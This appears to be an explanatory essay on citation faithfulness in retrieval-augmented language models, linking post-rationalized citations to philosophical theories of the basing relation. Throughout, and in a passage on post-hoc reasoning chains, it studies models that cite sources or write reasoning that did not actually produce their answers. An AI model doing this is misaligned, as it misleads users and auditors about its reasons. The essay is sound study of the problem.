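# Testing whether a model's answer is based on the evidence it cites

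## What it means for an answer to rest on its cited evidence

Language models that answer questions from documents often attach citations to show where each statement comes from. A reader who trusts a citation assumes that the cited document supports the statement and that the model got the statement from that document. Researchers have workable methods for checking the first assumption, but the second is much harder to check. Tests for it range from deleting the cited passage to editing a model's internal states while it runs.

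In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies two documents. The first begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the second begins "Berlin has the best night-life". The model answers that the capital is Berlin and cites the first document. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from what it learned in training, as nearly any model could, and then found a passage that fits. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization. The reader sees the same text either way. If the model had cited the second document instead, an attentive reader would have caught the problem, because a remark about night-life does not establish which city is the capital.

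### Two sources for one answer

The documents in the example reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method with a two-part system. A retriever turned the question into a vector and looked up the closest matches among 21 million hundred-word passages of Wikipedia. A generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, received the question and the best few passages, then wrote the answer. A model's context is the text it receives along with the question. Its parametric memory is what it can recall from its trained weights without help from that text.

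A model that uses retrieval can still draw on its parametric memory. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8 percent of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero on these. The passages may still have helped with some of them, since a document can hold clues without containing the answer word for word. The source of an answer can also change in the middle of a phrase. One version of the system could draw on a different passage for each token. When it wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, a passage that named the novel had a high weight at the word "Sun", but after that word the weights evened out across the passages. A model without retrieval, given only the opening "The Sun", also completed the title.

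### How the model produces it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given all the text so far, and the next token comes from that distribution. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, a method for tracing statements back to parts of the context, define the probability of a whole response as the product of these steps. For a response R with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, a context C and a question Q:

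p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

Such products shrink quickly as answers get longer. For example, a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here about −10.5) and ratios into differences. Suppose that deleting a passage lowers the probability of an obscure answer from 0.9 to 0.009, so that its log-probability falls by 4.6. If the same deletion lowers the probability of "Berlin" from 0.99 to 0.98, its log-probability falls by only 0.01, about what one would expect for a fact the model can recall without the passage.

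The models in question are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream passes through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads followed by an MLP block, a small feed-forward network. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes each head and MLP block as taking the current residual stream as input and adding its output back to it, so the stream is the only channel between them. Attention heads use the current position and all earlier ones, while MLP blocks work on each position alone. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

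In the Berlin case, anything the first document contributes to the word "Berlin" must travel through attention heads, because nothing else moves information from one position to another. A citation number usually comes after the words it supports, so "Berlin" is already in the text when the model produces the number. Attention heads can then match "Berlin" to the same word in a document, which is enough for post-rationalization.

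### Correctness, faithfulness and two kinds of attribution

Citation correctness means that the cited passage supports the statement. Citation faithfulness asks for more. On the definition that Wallat and colleagues propose, a citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if three things hold:

- the document is among those that the model retrieved as context;
- the document supports the statement;
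- the document causally affected the statement.

The first condition excludes sources found after the answer is written. Some systems search for citations only at that point, so their citations are unfaithful by design, however well they fit. The second condition is correctness again, and including it in faithfulness has a slightly odd result. If a model misreads a document and makes a false statement because of it, citing that document counts as unfaithful even though the document is the true source of the error. That seems acceptable, since the word "faithful" is supposed to tell readers what they can rely on.

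Most of the difficulty comes from the third condition. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract, and "causally affected" is broad enough to include what philosophers call deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes a belief but is not the reason the person holds it. Even so, the condition seems to fail fairly often in practice. Wallat and colleagues inserted words from earlier answers into other documents, checked whether the citations moved, and conjecture that post-rationalization is common.

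A year earlier, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, had noticed that two research communities were using the word "attribution" in different senses. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output, whether by exact match, by paraphrase or because the output follows from the source. Contributive attribution finds sources that influenced the model to produce the output. The paper defines contributive attribution only for training data, by comparing the model with one trained on everything except the source in question. For example, suppose a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If a model trained without some page would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometers", that page contributed to the answer. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the page did not contribute,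 because the content is unchanged.

Retraining a large model to test the effect of one page takes too much compute to be practical, but deleting a passage from the context and running the model again takes little. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the distinction between corroborative and contributive attribution to passages in the context, and show how the two can give different results. When a model misreads a fact in its context, a corroborative method may find nothing, since no passage supports the false statement, while a contributive method should identify the passage that the model misread. When a model answers from its training, a contributive method should not attribute the answer to any part of the context.

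In these terms, a faithful citation is both corroborative and contributive with respect to the context. The post-rationalized Berlin citation is only corroborative. The answer's contributive sources are in the training data, presumably a very large number of pages that mention the German capital, and the answer cites none of them.

### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people, between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. Someone may have learned at school that Berlin is the capital of Germany and also know that the atlas on her shelf shows it. The atlas gives her a good reason for the belief, but it is not why she believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for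 which the person holds the belief. Most philosophers think a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, though this is not enough, since people also base beliefs on bad reasons. If a juror hears conclusive evidence of guilt but convicts because of the defendant's face, the juror's belief that the defendant is guilty is unjustified despite the evidence.

We can apply the same relation to models and say that an answer is based on a passage when the passage is the reason for which the model gives it. Citation correctness then corresponds to having a good reason, and citation faithfulness to believing something for that reason. This comparison is an inference across two literatures. The causal theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat reasons and beliefs as a person's mental states, but a model need not have mental states to cite a passage. The structure still applies,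 because a passage can support an answer and we can ask whether the answer came from it. Philosophers have most often analyzed basing as a kind of causation, and Wallat and colleagues write their third condition the same way, so problems with the philosophical theory are likely to affect their definition too.

### What checking the source leaves open

A reader who follows the link in the Berlin answer compares a statement with a passage. Worledge and colleagues point out that corroboration is independent of the model, because the same sources would support the same output from a different model. Support depends on the two texts, which are identical whether the model used the passage or recalled the fact. Comparing them therefore cannot show which happened. The reader would need something else, such as further runs with a changed passage or a view of the model's internal states. The exception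 is a passage with content that could not have been in the model's training data, such as a memo written this morning. The model could not have recalled that content, though it could still have guessed it.

Someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany doesn't need to know whether the answer rests on its cited evidence, but someone using past answers to predict new ones does. Suppose a law firm tests a system on a hundred questions about familiar tenancy rules, checks every citation and finds that each one supports its answer. If the model was recalling the rules rather than taking them from the sources, the trial measured its memory. When the next question concerns a state with an unusual statute, the model may well give the familiar rule and cite the unusual statute as its source. Worledge and colleagues describe a similar concern, in which a lawyer wants to be sure that a generated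 rental contract does not borrow from contracts written for other states.

Corrections raise a similar problem. Lewis and colleagues showed that an operator can replace the document index when the world changes, without retraining the model. This only helps with answers that depend on the index. If a hospital lowers the maximum dose in its guideline, an answer based on the guideline should change too, while a recalled answer stays the same, possibly with a link to the new guideline. The citation is then incorrect as well as unfaithful, and a reader could notice the error. Before the correction, every check would have passed because the recalled answer still matched the guideline.

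An auditor who asks why a system recommended a treatment wants to know what led to the recommendation, which a list of documents that agree with it does not show by itself. Worledge and colleagues note that verifying a model's facts against outside sources does little to explain why the model produced them, and gives developers little help when the facts are wrong. If an answer never depended on a cited page, rewriting that page will not correct the answer.

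Audits of deployed systems have so far concentrated on support. The largest recent one concerns AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries over forty days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They split these into single claims and had a language model compare 98,020 of them with the full text of the cited pages. The cited pages failed to support 11.0 percent of the claims. Most of these claims did not appear in any cited page, but cited pages contradicted 2.7 percent of all claims checked. The checking looks reliable, since human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The 11 percent is probably too high, because the crawler skipped social media and video pages. Under the most generous assumption about those pages' contents,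 it drops to about 5.3 percent.

In the climate category, which consists largely of weather queries, only 48 percent of claims were supported. Xu and colleagues explain that the temperatures and wind speeds in these overviews came from Google's structured weather feeds, not from the text of the cited pages, and that the pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them. If the crawler had reached them sooner, many of the numbers would presumably have matched and the claims would have counted as supported, even though the numbers still came from the feeds.

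Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports a smaller test by Oumi, a company that builds tools for detecting unsupported claims. It found a third of claims unsupported, a much higher share than in the larger study, but it used difficult factual questions and only the fragments of each page that Google had marked as its source. Webb also admits that outsiders cannot know exactly what text Google's model received. Auditors in this position therefore have to assume even the first of the three conditions for a faithful citation, that the document was in the context. The 89 percent of claims that passed in the larger study may have come from the cited pages, the model's weights or a data feed that no citation mentions, and the count would be the same for any mixture of the three.

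## Why causing an answer is not enough to ground it

Wallat and colleagues' third condition, that the cited document causally affected the statement, is close to the simplest philosophical theory of basing. This simple causal theory holds that a belief is based on a reason if and only if the reason causes or sustains the belief. A reason can sustain a belief that something else caused. For example, someone might first believe a rumor because a friend repeated it, then read the court record and keep believing it because of the record. A model's answer is an event, not a lasting state, so for citations the question is mostly what caused it.

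The main argument for a causal theory goes back to Donald Davidson's 1963 work on action. As Blake-Turner presents it in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, a person often has several good reasons for doing something and acts on only one. For example, it is raining, my umbrella goes with my outfit, and it would also serve as a walking stick, but I bring it because of the outfit. All three count in favor of bringing it, so their merits cannot settle which one was my reason. The obvious proposal is that my reason was the one that caused me to bring it. Blake-Turner argues that the same holds for belief, since a person can recognize two pieces of evidence for something and believe it because of only one.

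In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri observes that many epistemologists treat the causal theory as the default, but he could not find a clear, explicit argument for it in their work, so he offers one. Reasons make a difference. If we learn that the eyewitness testimony had no effect on whether or how strongly a juror believes the defendant is guilty, we conclude that it was not the juror's reason. Something must also explain why one available reason is the basis for a belief and another is not. Causation would explain both facts, since causes make a difference too. The argument depends on no rival theory explaining these facts equally well, and Turri spends much of his paper attacking the rivals.

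In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, Bondy and Carter say they think the causal theory's standing is largely undeserved. They describe four versions of Sam, who believes it will rain today. In the first, she has only a hunch. In the second, she has a hunch and has also seen a reliable forecast, which she distrusts and ignores. In the third she trusts her horoscope, and in the fourth she trusts the forecast. Her belief is based on a reason only in the last two versions. The causal theory gets all four right, but so does a theory that makes basing depend on what Sam takes to be a good reason, without mentioning causes. Ordinary cases can't distinguish the two theories, which is why the literature is full of strange cases.

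### Tea and butterflies

The best-known strange case comes from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg, so he now believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause this belief, and he would not have formed it otherwise. But seeing Sylvia is not his reason for thinking that his leg hurts.

The case contradicts one half of the simple theory, the claim that causing a belief is sufficient for basing. A counterfactual test also gives the wrong result, because the second belief does depend on the first. But what the man believed about Sylvia had no bearing on his leg, and a loud bang would have had the same effect.

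One possible repair is to require that the reason support the belief, which a glimpse of Sylvia doesn't. Another is to require that the causal chain stay inside the person's mind, which rules out a chain that runs through a teacup. Either repair also handles a similar case that Turri takes from John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, in which Joe believes he is late for class, hurries, slips, lands on his back and so comes to believe that there are birds in the tree above him.

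A case from Kevin McCain is a counterexample to both repairs. Sally has good reasons for believing something. Those reasons set her thinking about how much she likes butterflies, and that thought causes her to believe it. Her reasons support the belief and cause it, and the whole causal chain is in her mind. Yet she doesn't believe it for those reasons, because the immediate cause of her belief was a thought with no bearing on its truth. So support and causation are not sufficient for basing. This case matters more for citations than Sylvia's does, because support and causation are the two conditions Wallat and colleagues require of a document in the model's context.

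One response to the butterflies case is to require that nothing come between reason and belief, and McCain's theory counts only direct causes. Turri describes a case that is a problem for a simple version of this requirement. Through a random malfunction in Wilt's brain, his belief that the lettuce has wilted immediately causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. No other mental state intervenes, but the lettuce is still not his reason. Many causal theorists therefore require that the reason cause the belief "in the right way" or "nondeviantly". This gives the correct verdict in every case so far only because we already know the verdicts. To use the theory to find out whether a belief was properly based, we would first need to know what the right way is.

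### The superstitious lawyer

Keith Lehrer's 1971 case challenges the other half of the theory, the claim that a reason must cause a belief to be its basis. A lawyer's client is charged with eight murders. The evidence shows that he committed the first seven, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards say so. He then goes back through the evidence and finds a long, complicated argument that proves the client's innocence on that count, and he recognizes it as a proof. But the murders were horrible, and he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found. Only his faith in the cards can overcome that wish, and the argument alone could not.

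Lehrer thinks the argument gives the lawyer knowledge. If he is right, and knowledge requires basing a belief on good reasons, then the lawyer's belief is based on an argument that neither caused nor sustains it.

Alvin Goldman replied that he found the example unconvincing. The more clearly he imagined the lawyer settling his belief solely by the cards, the more wrong it seemed to credit him with knowledge, or even with a justified belief. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, reports Robert Audi's fuller version of this objection. If the cards had come out the other way, the lawyer would have believed a falsehood. If they had pointed to the client's wife, he would have believed that she was the murderer. And if the client had been guilty, the lawyer would still have believed in his innocence. The lawyer's belief therefore looks true by luck.

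Korcz answers that these complaints concern the unreliability of the cards. If the cards were perfectly reliable and the lawyer knew it, the argument could still add to his justification, and he would still sincerely recognize it as a proof. This change removes the luck but doesn't answer Goldman's point, because the argument still has no effect on what the lawyer believes. Turri sides with Goldman but admits that he has found no way to argue for that verdict without begging the question. Bondy and Carter side with Lehrer about basing. They hold that the lawyer infers his client's innocence from the evidence, and that inferring a conclusion one believes from premises one believes is enough for basing. But they don't claim that the lawyer has knowledge, so they give up part of what Lehrer wanted the case to show.

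I think the disagreement is partly about why we care what a belief is based on. We might want to know whether the lawyer has thought properly about the evidence, which he has. We might instead want to predict what he will do when someone finds a hole in the argument, and he will go on believing in his client's innocence. Someone who relies on citations to predict or correct a model's answers has the second kind of interest, which favors Goldman.

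### Swain's standby reasons

Marshall Swain tried to accept Lehrer's verdict while keeping the link between basing and causation. On his theory, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it or, in a certain sense, would have caused it. A reason that only would have caused the belief is a standby reason, available but not at work. In overdetermination, by contrast, two causes are both at work and each is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the center, where either the four corner legs or the center leg alone would keep it upright.

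To decide whether the argument would have caused the lawyer's belief, Swain's test removes the actual cause, the card reading, but keeps both the belief and the argument in place and changes as little else as possible. If we took away only the cards, the lawyer would go back to believing that his client is guilty, and the argument would cause nothing. So we imagine that there was no card reading but the lawyer, who has his argument, believes in his client's innocence anyway. His wish to see the client guilty can't be getting in the way, or he would not have the belief. Without that obstacle, the argument would have caused the belief. On Swain's theory, then, the lawyer's belief is based on the argument after all.

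Joseph Tolliver objects to Swain's theory with the example of a physics student who measures a pendulum and finds that it is one meter long. From this she calculates that its period, the time it takes to swing over and back, is about two seconds. She also knows that one can calculate the length from the period. Her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length, and clearly not the reverse. To apply Swain's test to her belief about the length, we suppose that the measurement that caused it never happened but that she still held both beliefs. Her belief about the period would then have caused her belief about the length, so Swain's theory wrongly counts her belief about the length as based on her belief about the period.

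A defender could reply that the student would have to make a new inference, from period to length, and that the test should not allow such a large change to her situation. But the test has to allow some changes, such as removing the lawyer's powerful wish, so the defender would need a principle that permits this and rules out one line of arithmetic. Korcz doubts that there is a satisfactory one. He describes another lawyer, whose card reading leads her to dismiss the sound argument as mistaken. Without the reading, she would not have doubted the argument, and it would have caused her belief. Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief is based on an argument she rejects.

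A more basic objection is also that a standby reason makes no difference to the belief, so it is strange to call it the reason for which someone holds that belief. Turri imagines a deciding baseball game in which Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly and the Red Sox win 2–0. Pedro Martinez, who would have pitched and won if Schilling had not, spends the game in the clubhouse and, like the standby reason, makes no difference to the result.

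### Taking something to be a good reason

Doxastic theories drop the causal requirement. In the simplest version, a person's belief is based on a reason if the person takes that reason to be a good one for the belief. Tolliver's own theory is of this type, but he added a condition about how new evidence would raise the person's confidence, in order to handle the pendulum case. Such theories can count the lawyer's belief as based on the argument, since he recognizes the argument as a proof.

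People can be wrong about their reasons. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. It would be absurd to conclude that his belief that grass is green, or that he had eggs for breakfast, is now based on his belief in God. Turri gives a more ordinary example. Martin thinks that water on Mars and the abundance of suitable conditions across the universe are each good evidence for life elsewhere. Worn out by months of looking for an academic job, he believes in life elsewhere only because of the second. His situation seems only a little irrational, but the simple doxastic theory implies that it is impossible.

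People also base beliefs on reasons they have not recognized as reasons. Korcz imagines a bar whose subliminal messages about hot pretzels lead customers to believe that it sells them. He also describes Wiley, who drives into the desert with pictures of roadrunners in his mind and sees a blur cross the road. Wiley correctly concludes that it was a roadrunner, because he has read that small blurs in that desert usually are. When asked how he knows, he sincerely says that he saw the bird clearly, although his belief was based on what he had read.

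Korcz ended his 1997 survey by suggesting that either the right kind of cause or the right kind of judgment about a reason might be enough, and in 2000 he worked this into a combined theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, a belief can be based on a reason in either of two ways:

- The reason causes or sustains the belief through a chain made up only of beliefs, other reasons and inferences, and the person has not rejected the reason.
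- The person takes the reason to be a good one for the belief, has no contrary view, and takes it to be good partly because of the reason and the belief themselves.

The causal approach excludes the Sylvia case because a falling teacup is not a belief, a reason or an inference. The other approach counts the lawyer's belief as based on his reasons. It excludes Ezekiel's belief because his opinion about his reasons comes from Exidor rather than from the reasons themselves.

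Critics charge that the theory is ad hoc because it just joins a list of approved verdicts with an "or". Korcz had already named this in 1997 as the remaining challenge for any such account. The defense is that basing a belief on a reason means taking proper account of the evidence, and that people can do this by being moved by it or by reflecting on it. This explains why reflection should count for something, but not why reflection that leaves the belief unchanged should settle why the person holds it. The causal route also doesn't fully solve the problem of deviant chains, as Korcz acknowledges, because it is hard to specify which events belong in the chain. If Sally's reasons had caused a belief about butterflies rather than just a pleasant thought, every link would seem to qualify.

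### Three deviant routes to a cited answer

Language models could also reach correctly cited answers by deviant routes. The three cases below are hypothetical, and the comparison with deviant chains is an inference that Wallat and colleagues do not propose.

Suppose someone asks a small model where the inventor of Kevlar was born. The model's weights connect the name Stephanie Kwolek with New Kensington, Pennsylvania, but they connect Kevlar with Kwolek too weakly for the model to answer unaided. A retrieved passage names her as the inventor and gives her birthplace two sentences later. Her name alone triggers recall, and the model answers "New Kensington" and cites the passage. The passage supports the answer and helped cause it, since the model would have failed without the passage. But the sentence about her birthplace had no effect on the answer. If it had mistakenly named Pittsburgh,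 the model would still have answered "New Kensington". This is close to the butterflies case, where a good reason sets off something else that produces the result. The answer does rest on the passage for the inventor's identity, but a reader who follows the citation wants to know where the birthplace came from.

A passage can also affect an answer through its length or position. Suppose that a model, asked for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, gives "3 grams" a probability of 0.51 and "4 grams" 0.49, both from memory, and always outputs the more probable answer. An operator then puts a 300-word passage at the top of the context. This shifts the position of everything after it, which changes the computation slightly and raises the probability of "4 grams" to 0.52, so the model now answers "4 grams". The passage happens to give the same limit, and the model cites it, but 300 words on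 pruning roses would have had the same effect. The passage caused the answer through its length and position, not its content. The apparent size of the effect depends on the measure. The log-probability of "4 grams" rises by only about 0.06, while the dose in the output rises by a third.

In the last case, the content does matter, but the model misreads it. The model is asked when a city's tunnel opened and given this passage: "The bridge opened in 1932, two years after the tunnel. The 1930 census counted 40,000 people on the far bank." It mistakes the census year for the year the tunnel opened and answers "1930", which is correct. The passage supports the answer and caused it, but if the census had been in 1920, the model would have answered "1920".

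Blake-Turner discusses a human parallel, adapted from Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan. Folami knows that if Ebele carpooled to work, then Ebele's car is in the driveway. She sees the car there and concludes by bad logic that Ebele carpooled. The car happens to be good evidence for this, but she would have drawn the same conclusion on a Saturday, when it would not have been good evidence. Blake-Turner accepts that her belief is based on the car, but not that it is based on a good reason as such, since the fact that the reason is good played no part in her forming it. On that view, the tunnel answer is based on the passage, but not in a way that anyone should rely on.

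All three answers satisfy the causal clause of Wallat and colleagues' definition, and since the passages are in the context and support the answers, the definition counts all three citations as faithful. Wallat and colleagues probably did not intend this. They also list more concrete conditions that any faithful citation should meet, including that if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either make a different statement or arrive at the same one differently, for instance from other evidence or from memory. Our three citations fail this condition, because the model gives the same answer by the same route when someone changes the birthplace, the dose or the words "two years after". The condition is therefore stricter than the definition it is meant to make concrete, which suggests that they meant something narrower by "causally impacted", such as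 an effect that depends on the supporting information.

### The rival theories and the Berlin citation

Moving to a noncausal theory would make things worse. For the post-rationalized Berlin citation, Swain's test removes the recall and keeps the answer and the document. A model that reads competently would then have got "Berlin" from the document. The document is therefore a standby reason, and Swain's theory counts the answer as based on it. The same would hold for many post-rationalized citations, at least those whose documents are clear enough for the model to have used. The pendulum objection applies here too, because the answer led the model to the document in the actual run, but Swain's theory implies that the answer depended on the document.

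A doxastic theory raises a different problem. A model may not have beliefs about its reasons, but a citation is the closest thing in its output to taking a passage to be a good reason for an answer. Someone who accepted the simple doxastic theory and read citations this way would treat every citation as proof that it is faithful. Ezekiel's case shows why that is a mistake. Suppose training has taught a model to put a citation after every sentence, whatever the sentence came from. Its citations then reflect that training, just as Ezekiel's opinion of his reasons reflects what Exidor told him.

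Korcz's combined theory would exclude a model that cited the first document every time, because neither the answer nor the document's content would help explain the citation. The Berlin citation is harder to exclude. The model cites the first document because the answer is "Berlin" and that word appears in the document, so the answer and the content both help explain the citation, much as Korcz requires. A defender of the theory would have to say that matching a word is not the same as taking the document to be a good reason. That seems right, since the same matching could lead the model to cite the document about Berlin's nightlife. But when the model cites the document that does name the capital, the citation doesn't show whether the model matched a word or registered that the document supports the answer.

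## Repairs to the causal theory and the test each implies

The noncausal theories have trouble excluding the post-rationalized Berlin citation, so it seems better to keep the causal requirement and work out what "in the right way" means. Kevin McCain, in a 2012 paper, limits the causal routes from reason to belief that count. Turri looks for a habit of thought behind the causation, and Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, asks why the reason has its effect. All three theories are about people, but each also suggests something to look for when testing a model.

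### A fire with two possible causes

McCain builds on James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, in a regular way in at least some circumstances. An intervention sets X from outside and suspends whatever normally controls it. It must not affect Y except through X, and its own causes must not affect Y by another route. Real experiments only approximate this. Deleting a passage to see whether it affected an answer also moves the text after it, and that shift may itself change the answer, as in the painkiller case. Changing "60 days" to "45 days" inside the passage comes closer to an intervention on what the passage says.

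McCain's example separates two kinds of cause. Agent Smith plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device malfunctions, but the room's wiring short-circuits and throws a spark that starts a fire.

X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen list of variables, if an intervention on X could change Y while we hold every other variable on the list fixed at some value, not necessarily its actual one. The short circuit is not a direct cause of the fire, because it works only through the spark. Once we fix whether there is a spark, adding or removing the short circuit doesn't affect the fire. The device is a direct cause even though it failed, because with oxygen but no short circuit or spark, there will be a fire if the device works and none if it doesn't.

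A direct cause in this sense may have had nothing to do with what happened, so McCain also needs the notion of an actual cause. To test whether X was an actual cause of Y, we choose a path from X to Y and fix the values of Y's direct causes that lie off that path. We may choose any values that would leave Y unchanged while X keeps its actual value, and these values form the redundancy range. X is an actual cause of Y if, for some path and some choice of values within this range, changing X would change Y.

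The short circuit passes the test because, with oxygen present and the device broken, removing the short circuit prevents the fire. The device fails the test. While it is broken, the fire needs both the spark and the oxygen, and together they cause a fire whether or not the device works. A retrieved page whose data table failed to load is like the broken device, because the table could have supplied the answer but something else did.

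### McCain's three conditions

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a person's belief is based on her reasons at a given time if and only if:

- each of the reasons is a direct cause of the belief;
- each of the reasons is an actual cause of the belief;
- the belief would survive if we set all its other direct causes to zero and kept the reasons as they are.

The variables are mostly mental states, such as beliefs, perceptions and desires. McCain also lists any outside influence that might plausibly affect the belief, including a ray from Alpha Centauri.

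The third condition concerns the strength of the reasons. Suppose a woman has slight evidence that her brother will win a race and badly wants him to win. She believes he will win only because of the evidence and the wish together. Her evidence is a direct cause and an actual cause, but she would not hold the belief without the wish, so it is not based on her evidence in the way that justification requires. If the evidence and the wish were each enough alone, the evidence would meet the condition, because the redundancy range allows us to remove the wish first.

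The theory correctly implies that the man's belief that his leg hurts is not based on his belief about Sylvia. If we hold fixed that he has scalded his leg, changing his belief about Sylvia makes no difference to his belief that his leg hurts. In the butterflies case, Sally's reasons affect her belief only through the pleasant thought, so they are not direct causes. They also fail the third condition, because her belief disappears if we remove the thought.

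The third condition can't apply to everything that contributes to a belief. A spark isn't enough for a fire if we remove the oxygen, and no evidence is enough for a belief if the person isn't awake. McCain avoids this problem by leaving such background conditions off the list. Someone testing a model would have to make the same kind of choice about the user's question, since it is a direct cause of any answer and no passage would produce the answer without it.

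Some critics deny that a cause is required at all. McCain thinks the superstitious lawyer example is easy to resist, but he takes a case from Jonathan Kvanvig more seriously. In it, Jim runs for Congress out of irrational motives. He comes to realize this, and also that the reasons he has been giving others are good, although they still don't motivate him. Kvanvig holds that Jim's candidacy has become more rational, which a causal theory seems unable to explain. McCain replies, in part, that Jim now has good reasons he could act on but doesn't yet. The same reply seems right for a model that recalls an answer and then finds a good source for it. The source helps the reader, but the answer still came from memory.

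### Chains of reasoning and lists of variables

A drawback of the directness condition is that it makes basing non-transitive. Suppose a detective infers from the mud on a gardener's boots that he was in the field, and from this that he was not in the house. On McCain's theory, her belief that he was not in the house is not based on the mud, because the mud affects it only through her belief about the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that McCain excludes deviant chains by excluding all chains, and asks whether the theory still picks out what we ordinarily call a person's reasons. Ye makes a similar complaint about directness in general. Someone who infers "p and q" from "p and q and r", and then infers "p" from "p and q", seems to believe "p" on the basis of "p and q and r".

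McCain answers that the last belief in a chain still depends on the first, and that it is justified only if every belief along the way is properly based. It makes sense to check citations one step at a time too. If a passage says that a company was founded in 1962 and the model works out that the company was 38 years old in 2000, we can check whether the model took the year from the passage and then whether it took the age from the year.

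*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines faithfulness for this kind of chain, which has a starting expression, a written reasoning step and a solution. A chain can match the correct one line by line and still be an explanation made up afterwards, so the paper's stronger definition considers what happens when the written step is altered and no longer follows from the starting expression. A model that reasons perfectly step by step would produce its solution from the altered step alone, while a model that skips the step would ignore the alteration and work from the starting expression. In McCain's terms, the starting expression is only an indirect cause of the first model's solution, and the written step is not a cause of the second's.

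Whether a cause is direct also depends on which variables we include, and this problem is harder. If we leave out the spark, the short circuit becomes a direct cause of the fire, and if we leave out the thought about butterflies, Sally's reasons become direct causes of her belief. McCain follows Woodward in choosing the variables to suit the purpose of the inquiry, and for beliefs he can at least start from the person's mental states.

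We have no such starting point for a transformer. If the list of variables contains only the question, the passage and the answer, any passage that affects the answer is a direct cause of it. If the list includes the residual stream after every layer, no passage is a direct cause, because the final state of the stream fixes the probabilities of the next token. A useful list lies in between. In the Kevlar case, the passage as a whole might meet all three conditions. But if we list the sentence that names Kwolek and the sentence that gives her birthplace as separate variables, we find that the second had no effect on the answer.

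The list also matters when something inside the head goes wrong. McCain imagines that Sally's reasons cause her belief through a strange neural pathway that includes a non-mental brain state. He counts her belief as based on her reasons, since the right mental states cause it and it doesn't matter how the brain does so. Ye disagrees about a similar case, in which a person's belief that all humans are mortal causes her to believe that she is mortal, but only through a glitch, without her seeing the connection. McCain could put the glitch on the list. Setting it to zero would then remove the belief, and the third condition would fail. But he could equally put Sally's strange pathway on the list, and then her belief would fail the condition too, so he needs a reason to include the glitch and leave out the pathway.

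### Habits of thought

Turri proposes that a person holds a belief for a reason if and only if the reason's causing the belief manifests at least some of the person's cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting one's senses, trusting what people say, or reasoning by modus ponens (from "p" and "if p then q" to "q"). Bad habits of reasoning also count.

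Turri doesn't define manifestation, but explains it with examples. In one, a baby knocks over a glass of orange juice, which falls and breaks. In another, he sees a glass carafe fall from the table and catches it because he knows glass is fragile. The glass breaks and the carafe stays whole because each is fragile, but only the breaking manifests fragility.

The man who scalds his leg has a habit of believing that he is in pain when he is, and the last link in the causal chain manifests that habit. But Turri requires the whole relation between reason and belief to manifest a trait, and the man has no habit of taking Sylvia's presence as a sign of pain. In the case of Wilt and the lettuce, a random malfunction links the two beliefs, so that link doesn't manifest a habit either.

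Ye has a good counterexample to Turri's definition. Whenever Joe believes he is late for class he runs, and whenever he runs he believes he is running. He therefore has a reliable habit of believing he is running when he believes he is late, but being late is not his reason for believing it. Turri could say this isn't a cognitive habit, because it works through Joe's legs. Ye replies that ordinary inference also works through something physical, brain activity. This reply is a little unfair, since the brain's activity carries out an inference, while running gives Joe something new to notice. But Turri's definition requires only a habit of forming beliefs in certain circumstances, and Joe has one.

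Other dispositional theories require a narrower disposition. In the version Blake-Turner describes, the person must be disposed to treat the reason as counting in favor of the belief or action. Someone who treats a reason this way will tend to give it when asked, and to drop the belief if she learns that the reason is false or doesn't support it. This version seems to handle the case of Joe, who would not doubt that he was running if he learned mid-stride that he was early.

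Blake-Turner illustrates the idea with two people who have each drafted a scathing email. Aidan sends his because it will feel good to tell the other person off. Diana doesn't intend to send hers, but the thought of how good it would feel makes her finger tremble on the mouse button, which sends the email. The same consideration causes both people to send their emails, but only Aidan's sending manifests a disposition to treat it as a reason.
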